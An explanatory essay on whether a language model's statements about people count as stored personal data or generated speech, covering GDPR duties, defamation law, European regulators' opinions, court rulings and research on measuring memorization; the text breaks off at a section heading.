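# Whether a Language Model's Statements About People Are Stored Data or Generated Speech

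## What a model does when asked about a person, and which duties follow

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them about politicians, doctors, job applicants and neighbours. Many of the answers are right, but some are wrong, and a few falsely link someone to a crime or scandal.

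Lawyers, regulators and computer scientists disagree about how to classify a model's answer about a person. On the storage view, the model holds information about people and retrieves it on request. On the generation view, the model holds only statistical patterns and uses them to generate each statement anew. On the opinion view, the answer is not an assertion of fact, because it is a judgement or because the company has warned readers not to rely on it.

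Treating a model's statements about people as stored data or as generated speech has different legal consequences. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives people rights over data about them, and those rights apply most broadly if the model itself contains such data. Defamation law makes a speaker liable for a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation, so the dispute there is over whether anyone made a factual claim and, if so, who.

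### How a model writes a sentence about a person

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The developer sets the weights by training the model to predict each next token in a huge quantity of text, much of it from the web. When the model assigns a low probability to the token that actually came next, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability.

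Repeated training to predict text leaves grammar, style and facts in the weights, because a model that puts "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in" predicts text better than one that does not. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) use that example in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* to argue that memorization, the capacity to reproduce particular training text or facts, is partly deliberate. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and freeze the weights, so a user's question does not change them.

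When the question arrives, software picks one token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole sentence of n tokens, given a question q, is therefore a product:

P(w₁ … wₙ | q) = P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each word a model generates constrains the next. If the text so far is "In 2014 a court convicted Anna Berg of", almost nothing but the name of an offence fits. Offences therefore share nearly all the probability, and the model will pick one even if no training text connected Anna Berg with a court. Researchers call the result a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no support in the model's sources.

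Chatbots usually sample, which means that they draw the next token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives token i a raw score zᵢ, then

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Halving the temperature T squares the ratio between the probabilities of any two candidates. If one date has a probability of 98% and the next 1%, the ratio rises from 98 to about 9,600, and the model will almost always give the first date. If the leading date has 6% and the next 5%, the ratio rises only from 1.2 to 1.44, and repeated questions will still produce different dates. At a temperature of zero the software always picks the most probable candidate, but if the candidates are nearly equal, a small change in the wording of the question can change which one that is.

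*Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, shows this happening with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. Asked for Donald Trump's date of birth, the model gave 14 June 1946. For Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, it gave 9 October 1987 at temperature zero, 14 October at 0.5 and 3 October at 1.0, and a slightly reworded question produced 11 October. The firm inferred that the weights linked Schrems to October 1987 and that the day was a guess. It reported only one answer per setting, for one man, so the test gives no error rate, but the pattern is the one expected from the arithmetic.

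When asked about "Maximilian" Schrems, the same model gave 11 October with fairly high probability, so whether the model "has" a fact can depend on which form of a name the user types.

VISCHER suggests that companies program chatbots to answer only above some probability threshold. This would suppress many guesses, but not errors that appear often in the training text, because a high probability measures only agreement with that text.

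### Three places the information can sit

The weights are only one source for a model's answer. Everything above concerned recall from weights, in which the model answers without looking anything up. The weights contain no row or file labelled "Anna Berg", and the company cannot read what the model would output about her directly from them.

Many chatbots now also search the web or a database and paste the results into the model's input before it writes. In such a retrieval-based answer, the information about a person is in a document with a publisher and an address. The chatbot company can stop using that document, and the person can also take action against the publisher. But the model still writes the sentence, and it can misreport a correct page or merge pages about two people with the same name.

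The third place is the record of conversations. Services keep past chats under a user's account, and some keep short notes about the user that software adds to later chats. These are ordinary stored records that a company can search, copy, correct and delete. They often concern someone other than the account holder. For example, an employee who asks for help with a complaint against her boss adds information about the boss to the service's records. A name may also appear in an answer because the user typed it. VISCHER gives the example of a user who asks for a love letter to a childhood sweetheart and supplies the sweetheart's name.

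VISCHER complains, fairly, that data protection lawyers commonly fail to distinguish these sources. The dispute over storage and generation is about the weights, since nobody seriously doubts that a saved chat is stored data.

### The case for each view

The storage view is strongest when a model always gives the same answer. If someone asks for Trump's birthday and no search tool is running, the date can only come from the model. Nolte and colleagues argue that the way data is encoded does not matter legally. Nobody can see a face in the numbers of a JPEG file or hear a voice in those of an MP3, yet both files are personal data if they allow someone to identify a person. They conclude that a model is itself personal data if someone can extract personal data from it by reasonable means, so storing, sharing or downloading the model counts as processing that data. They cite estimates that models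 memorize between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training text word for word. Even 0.1 percent is a lot of text when the training set covers much of the web.

Schrems's birthday is the strongest case for the generation view. VISCHER compares the model to a program that strings together random names and dates. If readers believe that the person exists, the program has produced personal data, although it never contained any. Hamburg's data protection authority went much further in 2024 and argued that language models store no personal data at all, a position VISCHER rejects because of answers like the one about Trump. In *Generative AI and data protection*, Ruschemeier (2025) argues that a search engine can delete or correct a link to a source, but a model produces a new text for each question, so correcting one wrong answer does nothing for the next. That is true of the text itself, but the company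 can still put an output filter, a rule outside the model, between the model and the user.

VISCHER holds that both views are right, but about different facts. It proposes testing a statement by varying the wording of the question and the temperature. If the statement stays the same in substance, the model probably contains it, and if it shifts, the model is filling a gap. But a model may consistently say that Anna Berg is Scandinavian because of the sound of her name, which is knowledge about names, not about her. A stable answer can also be stored and still be wrong, for instance when press reports always mention two people together and training attaches one person's job to the other.

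VISCHER also argues, more contestably, that a model contains personal data only for those who can reasonably expect someone to ask a question that draws the data out. A company that uses a model to polish its own letters would then hold no personal data in the weights, while the operator of a public chatbot running the same model would. Even that operator, in VISCHER's view, need only expect questions about public figures until questions about other people turn up. This seems generous to operators, since people often look up landlords, dates and future employers, most of whom are private persons.

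The opinion view concerns what a statement counts as, not where it comes from, so it is compatible with the other two views. A company can argue both that its model generated the text and that the text does not assert a fact. One version of the argument is based on content, since a phrase like "a poor employer" is a judgement that no record could settle. The other is based on the setting. It holds that users know a machine is predicting words and have seen the notice that answers may be wrong, so they should treat the output as a lead to check. This second version would cover any statement, even a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime, so it matters far more in litigation.

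### What the GDPR requires, and of whom

The GDPR defines personal data in Article 4(1) as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Processing, under Article 4(2), covers practically anything done with such data, including collecting, storing, retrieving, using or disclosing it. The duties fall on the controller, defined in Article 4(7) as whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how the data is processed. For a public chatbot, that is ordinarily the company that runs it. An employer who uses the chatbot to vet Anna Berg becomes a controller for that use. Someone who asks about her out of private curiosity does not take on these duties, because Article 2 exempts purely personal and household activity.

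Ruschemeier argues that when a model outputs a name with biographical details of a real person, the company is processing personal data whether or not the details are right. Vischer accepts that an output can be personal data even when the model contains none. So even if the generation view is correct, it exempts only the model's weights from the GDPR, which still covers its answers.

Under the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, controllers must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. Article 5(2) requires them to be able to show that they comply. Whether data is inaccurate depends on the purposes of the processing. People use chatbots to find things out, and companies sell them for that, which counts against the argument that a wrong birth date is not inaccurate because the model's purpose is to produce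 plausible text.

Four further provisions complete the picture:

- Article 6 requires a lawful basis for all processing. For text scraped from the web, Ruschemeier argues, the only candidate is the company's "legitimate interests", weighed against the interests of the people concerned.
- Article 15 lets a person find out whether a controller is processing data about them, and obtain a copy. The copy must not harm the rights of others, which matters when the data about Anna Berg sits in somebody else's chat.
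- Article 16 lets the person have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed.
- Article 17 lets the person have data erased on certain grounds, for example because the controller processed it unlawfully or no longer needs it.

The ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, applies the same accuracy wording in UK law and links it directly to the right of rectification. The accuracy principle binds the controller from the start, while rectification usually begins with a complaint.

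In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily be personal just because somebody could use it to identify an individual. White reported on 22 October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition. Negotiations on the final text cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position.

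The Court of Justice of the European Union has already decided whether a judgement about someone falls within the definition of personal data, in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same open-book examination four times and asked the accountancy institute for all the data it held on him. It sent 17 documents but withheld his examination script. The Irish regulator sided with the institute.

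In Nowak, the CJEU read "any information" in the definition of personal data to include opinions and assessments, provided that they relate to the person by their content, purpose or effect. Nowak's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were therefore both his personal data, and the comments could be the examiner's personal data too. Nowak brought his case under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the GDPR defines personal data in the same words.

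The ruling also limits what a person can do with such data. A candidate cannot use rectification to correct his wrong answers afterwards, because the script is meant to show what he knew on the day, and his errors are evidence of that. The data would be inaccurate if the institute had mixed up two candidates' scripts, or if the written comments did not record what the examiner thought. The judges also said that a candidate may be able to have the data erased once the examination is closed and nobody can challenge the result.

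### Defamation, and the line between fact and opinion

In US law a plaintiff traditionally had to show that the defendant had communicated a false and defamatory statement about them to someone else, without a privilege to do so. The GDPR does not require that anyone else see the statement. If Anna Berg types in her own name and is the only person to see the answer, she has a data protection complaint but, so far, no defamation claim.

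Since 1964 the US Supreme Court has required more of defamation plaintiffs, based on the constitutional protection of speech. Public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person suing over a matter of public concern must prove some fault, in practice usually negligence, and must prove actual malice to obtain punitive damages or damages presumed without proof of harm. If the defendant is a media organization, that person must also prove that the statement is false.

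The line between fact and opinion comes from the US Supreme Court's *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990). Michael Milkovich coached wrestling at an Ohio high school whose team had been in a brawl at a match. He testified about it before the state athletic association and later in court. The day after the court ruled, a newspaper sports columnist wrote that anyone who had seen the match knew Milkovich had lied under oath. The Ohio courts eventually treated the column as protected opinion because it ran under the columnist's name and photograph and readers expect invective on a sports page.

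The US Supreme Court reversed, and refused to create a separate constitutional privilege for opinion. It reasoned that putting "in my opinion" before "Jones is a liar" changes little, because the speaker still implies knowledge of facts that make Jones a liar. Two protections remain. On matters of public concern, at least where the defendant is a media company, there is no liability unless the statement can be proved false. And nobody is liable for words that a reader could not reasonably take as stating actual facts, such as obvious exaggeration or parody. A writer can therefore say that a mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting Marx and Lenin, but may be liable for implying that a coach committed perjury, because the coach's testimony on the two occasions can be compared.

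Both versions of the opinion view must be consistent with the Milkovich ruling. "A poor employer" may well still count as a judgement. The argument from warnings works only if the notice under the chat window stops a reasonable reader from taking a specific, checkable accusation as fact. Milkovich is a discouraging precedent, since neither the column's place on the sports page nor its general tone was enough to do this. But it does not settle the question, because a general warning that answers may be wrong differs from a columnist's byline.

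### One person under all three views

Anna Berg is an invented private person who runs a small bakery in an EU country. Users of a public chatbot ask about her, no search tool is running, and the model outputs three things about her. The table shows what the company that runs the chatbot would have to do under each view. The data protection duties come from the GDPR, and the defamation duties come from US law, as if she could sue there.

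| The model's statement | Storage view | Generation view | Opinion view |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Her correct birth date, which the training text often repeats | The company needs a lawful basis for holding the date and must give her a copy on request. It has nothing to correct. If she has a ground for erasure, it must remove the date from the weights. | The company owes the same duties for its answers and any saved copies, and none for the weights. It has nothing to correct. | A date is a fact, so the view does not help the company. Its GDPR duties stay. A true date defames nobody. |
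| (b) An invented conviction | The company must correct or erase the false link in the weights. It may also owe damages for defamation if others saw the answer and it was at fault. | The company has no stored entry to correct, but must take reasonable steps to stop the false answer, for instance with a filter. Its exposure to a defamation claim is the same. | If a court accepts that no reader would take the answer as fact, the company owes no defamation damages. It must still deal with the inaccurate data under the GDPR. |
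| (c) The remark that she is a poor employer | The remark is personal data under Nowak, so the company must supply it on request. It must correct it only in narrow cases, and erase it if she has a ground. | The company must supply any saved copy and deal with an erasure request for it. It has no remark in the weights to look for. | The company owes no damages if the remark implies no provable fact. Access and erasure rights remain. |

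Row (a) is the least intuitive because, under the storage view, the company has the most work to do when the model is right. Rights of access and erasure apply whether or not a statement is accurate.

In row (b), a company that wants to escape a duty to repair the weights will argue that the model stored nothing about Anna Berg and made up the conviction. That argument makes it hard to claim that the company merely passed on what others had written, so the accusation starts to look like its own. Whether the company is at fault remains open. If it has never heard of Anna Berg, it can say that it had no reason to suspect this particular error, but it loses that defence once she writes to complain and the answer appears again.

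For row (c), the comparison with Nowak fails on accuracy. An examiner's comment is inaccurate if it misrecords what the examiner thought, but a model has no settled assessment of Anna Berg to misrecord, and it may tell the next user that she is generous to her staff. She could still object that the remark is about a different Anna Berg, as when exam scripts are mixed up, or that it rests on a false fact such as unpaid wages. The claim about unpaid wages could also make the remark actionable under Milkovich, because a court can check a payroll.

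## The Hamburg regulator's argument that models store no personal data

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) published *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper that defends the generation view in detail. The authority supervises Meta locally because the company has an office in the city. It wrote the paper to stimulate debate, so the paper is not binding, but a company under the authority's supervision had good reason to rely on it.

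The Hamburg authority concluded that a company does not store personal data merely by keeping a language model on its server. This conclusion covers only the model. The GDPR applies as usual to the rest of the chatbot, meaning the user interface, the filters and any database or web search that feeds text to the model, and to its answers.

### From a name to fragments and vectors

The argument begins with how software cuts text into tokens. The authority ran the German question "Ist ein LLM personenbezogen?" (loosely, "Does an LLM store personal data?") through OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-3 and got 12 tokens. It then split the sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"). The name became "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the "ogen" at the end of "gelogen" is the same token that ends "personenbezogen". The software replaces each token with a number. So the model has no entry for "Mia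 Müller", only fragments that also appear in other words.

Training then relates the tokens to one another through vectors, or lists of numbers, which the HmbBfDI calls embeddings. In its example, "Mü" is followed more often, at least in some contexts, by "ller" (making "Müller") than by "he" (making "Mühe", or "effort"). The HmbBfDI holds that only relations of this kind remain from the training text. In its view, general patterns replace references to particular people, and the model's output is new text, unlike an entry that a database returns.

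One objection is that a model still stores its training text in coded form, as an encrypted file does. The authority replies that encryption pairs each plaintext with exactly one ciphertext, so the right key restores everything, while no key restores a model's training data. That is correct, but a model can hold some personal data without holding its whole training set. A JPEG file also permanently discards detail, yet a face in it can still be recognisable.

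The account of embeddings has a larger gap. The example covers only neighbouring fragments, not the rest of the preceding text. Compare two quantities:

P("ller" | "Mü")

P("14 June 1946" | "Donald Trump was born on")

The first reflects German spelling, while the second is about one man. The authority uses "embeddings" loosely for everything a model learns, but the vectors for single tokens are a tiny part of a model. GPT-3 has about 50,000 tokens with 12,288 numbers each, or some 618 million of its 175 billion weights (about 0.35%). Most of the other weights combine the tokens of a passage, which is how a model can connect a full name with a date.

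### The missing link to a person

The legal half of the argument depends on the words "relating to" in the GDPR's definition of personal data. The authority reviewed what the EU Court of Justice had accepted as personal data: IP addresses, examination answers, official memos on residence applications, vehicle identification numbers, and a character string that records what a web user has agreed to in online advertising. It argued that each one is a placeholder for a particular person or for something that belongs to that person, and so has a targeted association with somebody. In its view, a fragment such as "ller" has no such association, and neither does the vector that describes how "ller" behaves.

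The authority concluded from this that nobody needs to ask whether Mia Müller is identifiable, because the model holds no information that relates to her. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that people are reasonably likely to use, so the answer would vary with the model, the attacks available and their cost. By deciding first that the information in a model does not relate to a person, the authority could give one answer for every language model.

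Researchers had got models to reproduce training text, including personal details. The Hamburg regulator replied that a match may be coincidence, that reproduction typically takes a targeted attack, and that the attacker needs the original training data to confirm the text came from there. Under the Court's case law, a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it or if it takes disproportionate time, cost and labour. The regulator thought such attacks might be excluded on both grounds, and mentioned the German criminal provision on spying out data. Researchers had put the cost of one attack at 200 dollars, but the regulator objected that this covered only 25 million queries, not the expertise or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

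This reply confuses two different tasks. A researcher needs the training data to prove memorization, but a landlord who wants to know something about a tenant needs only an answer and has no reason to care how the model produced it. When a plain question is enough to get the fact, as with Trump's birthday, the user gets it without an attack or any extra effort.

### Rights that stop at the weights

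If a model stores no personal data, keeping it on a server is not processing personal data, and the rights of access, rectification and erasure cannot apply to the model. In a footnote, the authority added that the accuracy principle does not apply to it either. In the authority's example, a person types their name into a company's chatbot and gets false information. That person can demand access, rectification and, where there is a ground, erasure, at least for the input and the output.

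For Anna Berg, the hypothetical baker, the Hamburg argument leads to the same result as the generation view. The company would have to correct or delete a saved answer about her made-up conviction and keep the answer from recurring, but it would not have to change the weights.

The authority also concluded that if a developer trained a model on personal data without a legal basis, only the developer is responsible for the breach, and another company may lawfully use the model. This conclusion may matter more to businesses than the rest of the argument. On this view, a buyer would have little reason to ask where the training text came from.

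The regulator also advises operators to install filters and other safeguards against attacks that extract personal data from a model. This fits a little awkwardly with its thesis that models store no personal data. The two can be reconciled, since an answer about a real person is personal data even if the weights are not. But in giving this advice, the regulator accepts that the right question can draw real people's details out of a model that supposedly lost every reference to individuals.

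### Who agreed

Denmark's data protection authority had reached the same conclusion in guidance of October 2023, which the Hamburg paper cites. It compared a model to a statistical report, which is made from personal data but contains only aggregated conclusions and so is not itself personal data. The comparison suits a model that predicts electricity demand, for example, but it suits a chatbot less well, as critics soon pointed out.

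German industry bodies made a similar argument in 2025, when the federal data protection commissioner consulted on personal data in AI models. Bitkom, the association of digital companies, stressed in *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) that models are not databases and that training serves to find patterns and structures. The internet industry association eco argued that trained models generally have no access to the raw data and that their outputs contain no personal information, so using them is comparable to using anonymised data. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) made the same case to parliament and government, writing in *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen verhältnismäßig und risikobasiert umsetzen* (2025), an entry in the federal lobbying register, that language models store no data.

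All three represent companies that would have fewer duties if their arguments were right. Bitkom's point is true, but the definition of personal data does not mention databases. The claim about outputs may hold for a model that sorts invoices, but not for a chatbot that answers questions about named people. The BDI also wanted regulators to judge anonymity by context and risk, but if models stored no personal data, there would be no risk to judge.

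### The European regulators' test

In September 2024 the Irish authority, which leads the supervision of Meta in the EU, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The national authorities use the EDPB to agree on common interpretations of the GDPR. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, concluded that such a model does not always fall outside the definition, and that authorities must examine each model.

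In the board's view, a model can never count as anonymous if its purpose is to supply data about people in the training set. One example is a model tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice. Another is a model designed to reply with personal data from its training when someone asks about a specific person. General chatbots come close to the second example because developers want them to answer questions about politicians and actors correctly without a search tool, though the developers will say they did not design them to supply personal data.

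For all other models, the board found that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. The numbers differ from the original text, but somebody may still be able to get the information out. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of the following are insignificant, counting all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

- the likelihood that someone extracts from the model, directly or by statistical inference, personal data about people whose data went into its training;
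- the likelihood that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The board included accidents, whereas the Hamburg paper had considered mainly skilled attackers. It also rejected the argument from format, because information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection, which the board called "particularly true" for AI models. It counted inaccurate data inferred from statistics as well as accurate data. It put the burden on the company, which has to document how it chose its sources, what it did to make people less identifiable and how well the model resists attack.

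The board's wording of the test is not quite consistent. Elsewhere in the opinion, it requires evidence that personal data "cannot" be extracted and that no output relates to the people in the training set. A model that gives out a stranger's telephone number once in ten million answers might pass the test of insignificant likelihood but would fail this stricter version.

The test is also limited to people whose data the developer used for training, which matters for invented statements. If no training text mentioned Anna Berg, the opinion gives her no ground for calling the weights data about her, even if the model accuses her of fraud every time it is asked about her. She would have to rely on the GDPR applying to the answers.

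The EDPB took a much stricter view of unlawful training than Hamburg had. In its view, a company deploying another developer's non-anonymous model should first make an appropriate check that the developer did not break the law in training it, for instance by looking at the source of the data and at whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The original breach stops mattering only if the developer has made the model anonymous and running it involves no personal data.

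The opinion tells supervisory authorities what to take "utmost account" of when they investigate, but it is not a court ruling. Nolte and colleagues read it as implying that most models trained on personal data are themselves personal data. The board did not go that far, but its conditions would be hard to meet for a developer who has trained a model on a large part of the web.

### The name in the question as the means of identification

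Nolte and colleagues also answered the Hamburg and Danish authorities. Their best point is that a model differs from a statistical report because anyone can type Anna Berg's name into it, while a table of average incomes offers no way to look up what she earns. They add that a wrong or partial detail can still be personal data, much as a blurred photograph can still identify someone.

An experiment with GPT-J, a freely available model with six billion weights, also challenges the regulator's argument. The model completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". After researchers changed the weights with an editing tool, it answered "Macron", while its answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same. If someone can change one fact about one person by changing the weights, it is difficult to maintain that the weights contain only patterns of language.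 But a differently worded question about the president still produced "Trump", so the fact was not stored in a single place that the tool overwrote. The experiment covers one very famous man and provides little evidence about people whom the training text seldom mentions.

A related reply treats the prompt itself as the means of identification. An example in the Hamburg paper illustrates this. The authority explained that a library card showing only a number is personal data for anyone who can look up that number in the library's records. On this view, the weights are like the card because they identify nobody until someone adds a name, and the two together then yield information about a person. VISCHER's emphasis on who can expect the question rests on the same reasoning.

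A defender of Hamburg could object to the library comparison because the library's records reveal who the cardholder is, whereas a chatbot user already knows whom the question is about and wants to learn something else. That difference is real, but it supports the storage view. If the question supplies only the name, the birth date must come from the weights, and the date is the information that relates to the person.

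Nolte and colleagues admit that access and erasure are hard to carry out on the weights. They suggest that a company could answer an access request by questioning the model about the person, or letting the person propose the questions, and looking for details that keep coming back, as in VISCHER's test. The reply should warn that it is an approximation. For erasure, they find that retraining is often impossible because of its cost and that unlearning methods are far from ready. They accept that some providers may be able to filter answers instead of removing data from the model. But they disagree with Hamburg on principle, because they hold that a duty still applies when it is hard to fulfil.

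### What happened in Cologne

The Hamburg regulator may have abandoned its argument that models store no personal data. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its Llama models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. A consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training. The court heard the case on 22 May 2025 and also heard from Thomas Fuchs, who heads the Hamburg authority.

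*AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025) reports that Fuchs, the Hamburg commissioner, abandoned the opinion that language models are not personal data during a six-hour hearing, voiced serious concerns about Meta's training, and announced an urgency procedure to stop it in Germany. Pesch, a law professor at Erlangen-Nuremberg, did not attend the hearing and relied on matching accounts from two people who did, one on the plaintiff's side and the other an independent observer. The three-page official minutes record that Fuchs made a statement, but not what he said.

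Other evidence neither confirms nor refutes the reported reversal. The judgment reports Fuchs's views on whether Meta had a legitimate interest and on what users could have expected, and neither point depends on whether a finished model contains personal data. His opposition to Meta does not prove a change of mind either, because the 2024 paper already held that training on personal data must comply with the GDPR. In Computer Weekly's *Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe’s highest court*, Fuchs said that his office still thought the training should stop and predicted that the EU Court of Justice would decide the matter. The evidence for the reversal is therefore one author's credible report, based on two unnamed witnesses, and it would be wrong to cite it as an official withdrawal.

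The court refused the order on 23 May. After the brief review that urgent proceedings allow, it found that Meta could rely on its legitimate interest to train the models, since no less intrusive method would have worked as well and users could object or make their posts private. It did not think Meta was combining Facebook and Instagram data in a way the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids. The court had more difficulty with sensitive data about third parties, such as a post about a friend's illness. It held that the GDPR's ban on processing such data applies to untargeted training only once the person concerned asks for removal, and it left open a referral to the EU Court of Justice in later proceedings. The judgment is final, as heise online's *Urgent decision* notes, but the parties can still bring a full action. On 27 May the Hamburg authority dropped its plan to act against Meta, citing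 the need for a consistent European approach.

The court did not decide whether a trained model is personal data. It said that AI systems are not the same as a data archive and usually consist only of parameters for calculating probabilities, much like the Hamburg regulator's position in 2024. But it also recognised a legally relevant risk that a model will "remember" personal data and output it, and accepted that later deletion is possible only to a limited extent. It found that Meta's interests outweighed this risk, partly because information that occurs only once in a huge training set will probably be lost among the rest, and partly because Meta gave an assurance that it would leave objectors' data out of the training of future models, so that what the models had learned from it would fade.

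### New law in California and Luxembourg

California had by then answered the format question by statute. Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy act to list the formats in which personal information can exist. The list includes paper, video tapes and "abstract digital formats", including compressed or encrypted files and AI systems capable of outputting personal information. Because the test for AI systems is whether they can output personal information, the drafters did not have to decide whether weights "relate" to anyone.

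The statute is narrower than it looks because the act excludes publicly available information, such as government records and facts in widely distributed media, and much of what models learn about people comes from such sources. The word "capable" is also vague. A language model can in principle output any sentence about any name, including one that happens to be true, so a court would have to add a threshold of likelihood, which the European board's test already has.

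In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on the separate question of who must be able to identify the person. The case arose from the rescue of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the accountancy firm Deloitte, which had no access to the key. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) upheld their complaints.

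The Court held that comments expressing a personal opinion by their nature relate to their author. It also held that coded data may be anonymous for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people behind the codes. The SRB, however, held the key to the codes. Its duty to tell people about recipients depended on its own position when it collected the data, so it could not rely on the fact that Deloitte did not know who they were.

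The ruling does not concern AI models, but it supports VISCHER's idea that the same weights can be personal data for one company and not for another. The support is weaker than industry might hope, because Deloitte lacked a secret key, whereas anyone who knows Anna Berg's name can question a model about her. A company that uses a model to polish letters could also ask about her, so it can argue only that it is not reasonably likely to. The Court also repeated an earlier finding that data can become personal, indirectly, for a company that passes it to someone with the means of identification. That finding could apply to a developer who publishes weights for anyone to download.

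The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have removed that last possibility. Under it, information would not be personal for a company that could not itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The Hamburg regulator (HmbBfDI) objected, despite its own argument that models store no personal data. Its annual report for 2025, *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026), called the new definition too fundamental a change for a package meant to cut red tape. The member states also oppose the change, which has not become law, so the Court's interpretation of the existing definition still applies.

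### What the German consultation produced

The federal commissioner's consultation ran from 10 July to 31 August 2025, and two members of the commissioner's staff presented the results in January 2026. Their presentation, *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026), evaluated 30 submissions, more than half of them from business. On whether a language model can be anonymous, a sixth of the answers were "always", a sixth were "never", and two thirds favoured judging by risk and context. Bortnikov and Gosten noted that "always" contradicts the European board's opinion.

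Respondents were more evenly divided on the risk that someone extracts personal data from a model, which 37% called real or high and 27% called low. Another 9% said the output is newly generated and therefore not personal data. Their version of the generation view is stronger than that of the Hamburg regulator, which accepted that a model's answers can be personal data.

On individual rights, 76% of respondents favoured system-level measures, such as filters on inputs and answers or further training that teaches the model to withhold personal details. Only 4% thought unlearning was usable. Bortnikov and Gosten noted the criticism that filters treat the symptoms, and the reply that nothing else currently works. The figures come from a small, self-selected group and show what companies and experts think is feasible, not what the law requires. The presentation reported these opinions without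 stating the commissioner's own position.

### Which steps survive

The regulator's description of tokens and vectors is correct. A model holds no file on Mia Müller that anyone could open and correct, which is why access and erasure are so difficult in practice. But the claim that training removes every reference to individuals is too broad. It is probably true of most people the training text mentions once or twice, but it is false for people the text describes many times.

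The weakest step in the regulator's argument is from "no entry" to "no relation to a person". It relies on considering fragments one at a time, though a model never uses them that way, and the European Data Protection Board has rejected it. The EU Court of Justice has not yet ruled on a language model, so the legal question remains open. The argument that extracting personal data takes disproportionate effort still holds for details that only a skilled attacker could recover, but the board expects the company to show this for its particular model. Likewise, the argument that an unlawfully trained model can be used lawfully holds only where the model has been shown to be anonymous.

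Hamburg's practical conclusion has held up better than its reasoning. A company that receives Anna Berg's complaint will most likely install a filter whichever view it takes, but its reason for leaving the weights unchanged affects what she can demand later. On the Hamburg view, she has no right to have the weights changed, even if the technology improves. If the model is personal data, the company is leaving the weights alone only because it has no reliable way to change them, and she can insist on unlearning once a method works.

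## Training text recovered from models, in experiments and in court

The Hamburg regulator discounted experiments in which models reproduced their training text because a match could be coincidence and producing one took a skilled attack. Researchers have since examined both points. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London also ruled on whether training a model on song lyrics or photographs leaves the company holding copies of them.

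### How researchers measure memorization

A model has memorized a passage of its training text verbatim if it can reproduce the passage word for word, or very nearly. Researchers measure this by extraction, recovering the text by querying the model or inspecting its weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) describes the standard test. The researcher takes 100 tokens from a training document, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Fifty tokens are roughly 35 to 40 English words, so a chance match is very unlikely unless the text is a formula or a list.

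Most tests run the model at temperature zero, a method called greedy decoding, which gives a yes or no for each passage. It is more informative to calculate P(s | p), the probability of the true continuation s given the prefix p, by multiplying the probabilities of the continuation's 50 tokens. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 99%, it will reproduce the passage in about 61% of attempts. At 95% per token the figure falls to 8%, but someone who asks ten times still has a 55% chance of seeing the passage at least once. If 49 tokens are nearly certain and one ranks second with 45%, greedy decoding never produces the passage, although random sampling would produce it in more than 40% of attempts. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that studies using greedy decoding miss large amounts of text that a probabilistic calculation finds.

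Failing to extract a text does not prove that the model lacks it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows that a successful extraction can also mislead. When the prompt already contains the passage, a capable model copies it at essentially the same rate whether or not the passage was in its training data. Very short passages are also poor evidence because the model may have predicted them from ordinary usage. The paper recommends running the same test on comparable text from outside the training data and looking for a difference. The Hamburg regulator's concern about coincidence is therefore reasonable for a short phrase, but this comparison can address it.

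Privacy also depends on how often a passage appears in the training data. The most troubling passages are those that occur only once, whereas nobody is harmed if a model recites the national anthem, which may appear in thousands of documents. Researchers call a string k-eidetic memorized if they can extract it from the model and it appears in at most k training examples, a definition that *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) takes from earlier work by Carlini and colleagues. For example, an extractable home address that the model learned from a single web page has a k of 1.

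### Personal details in the early studies

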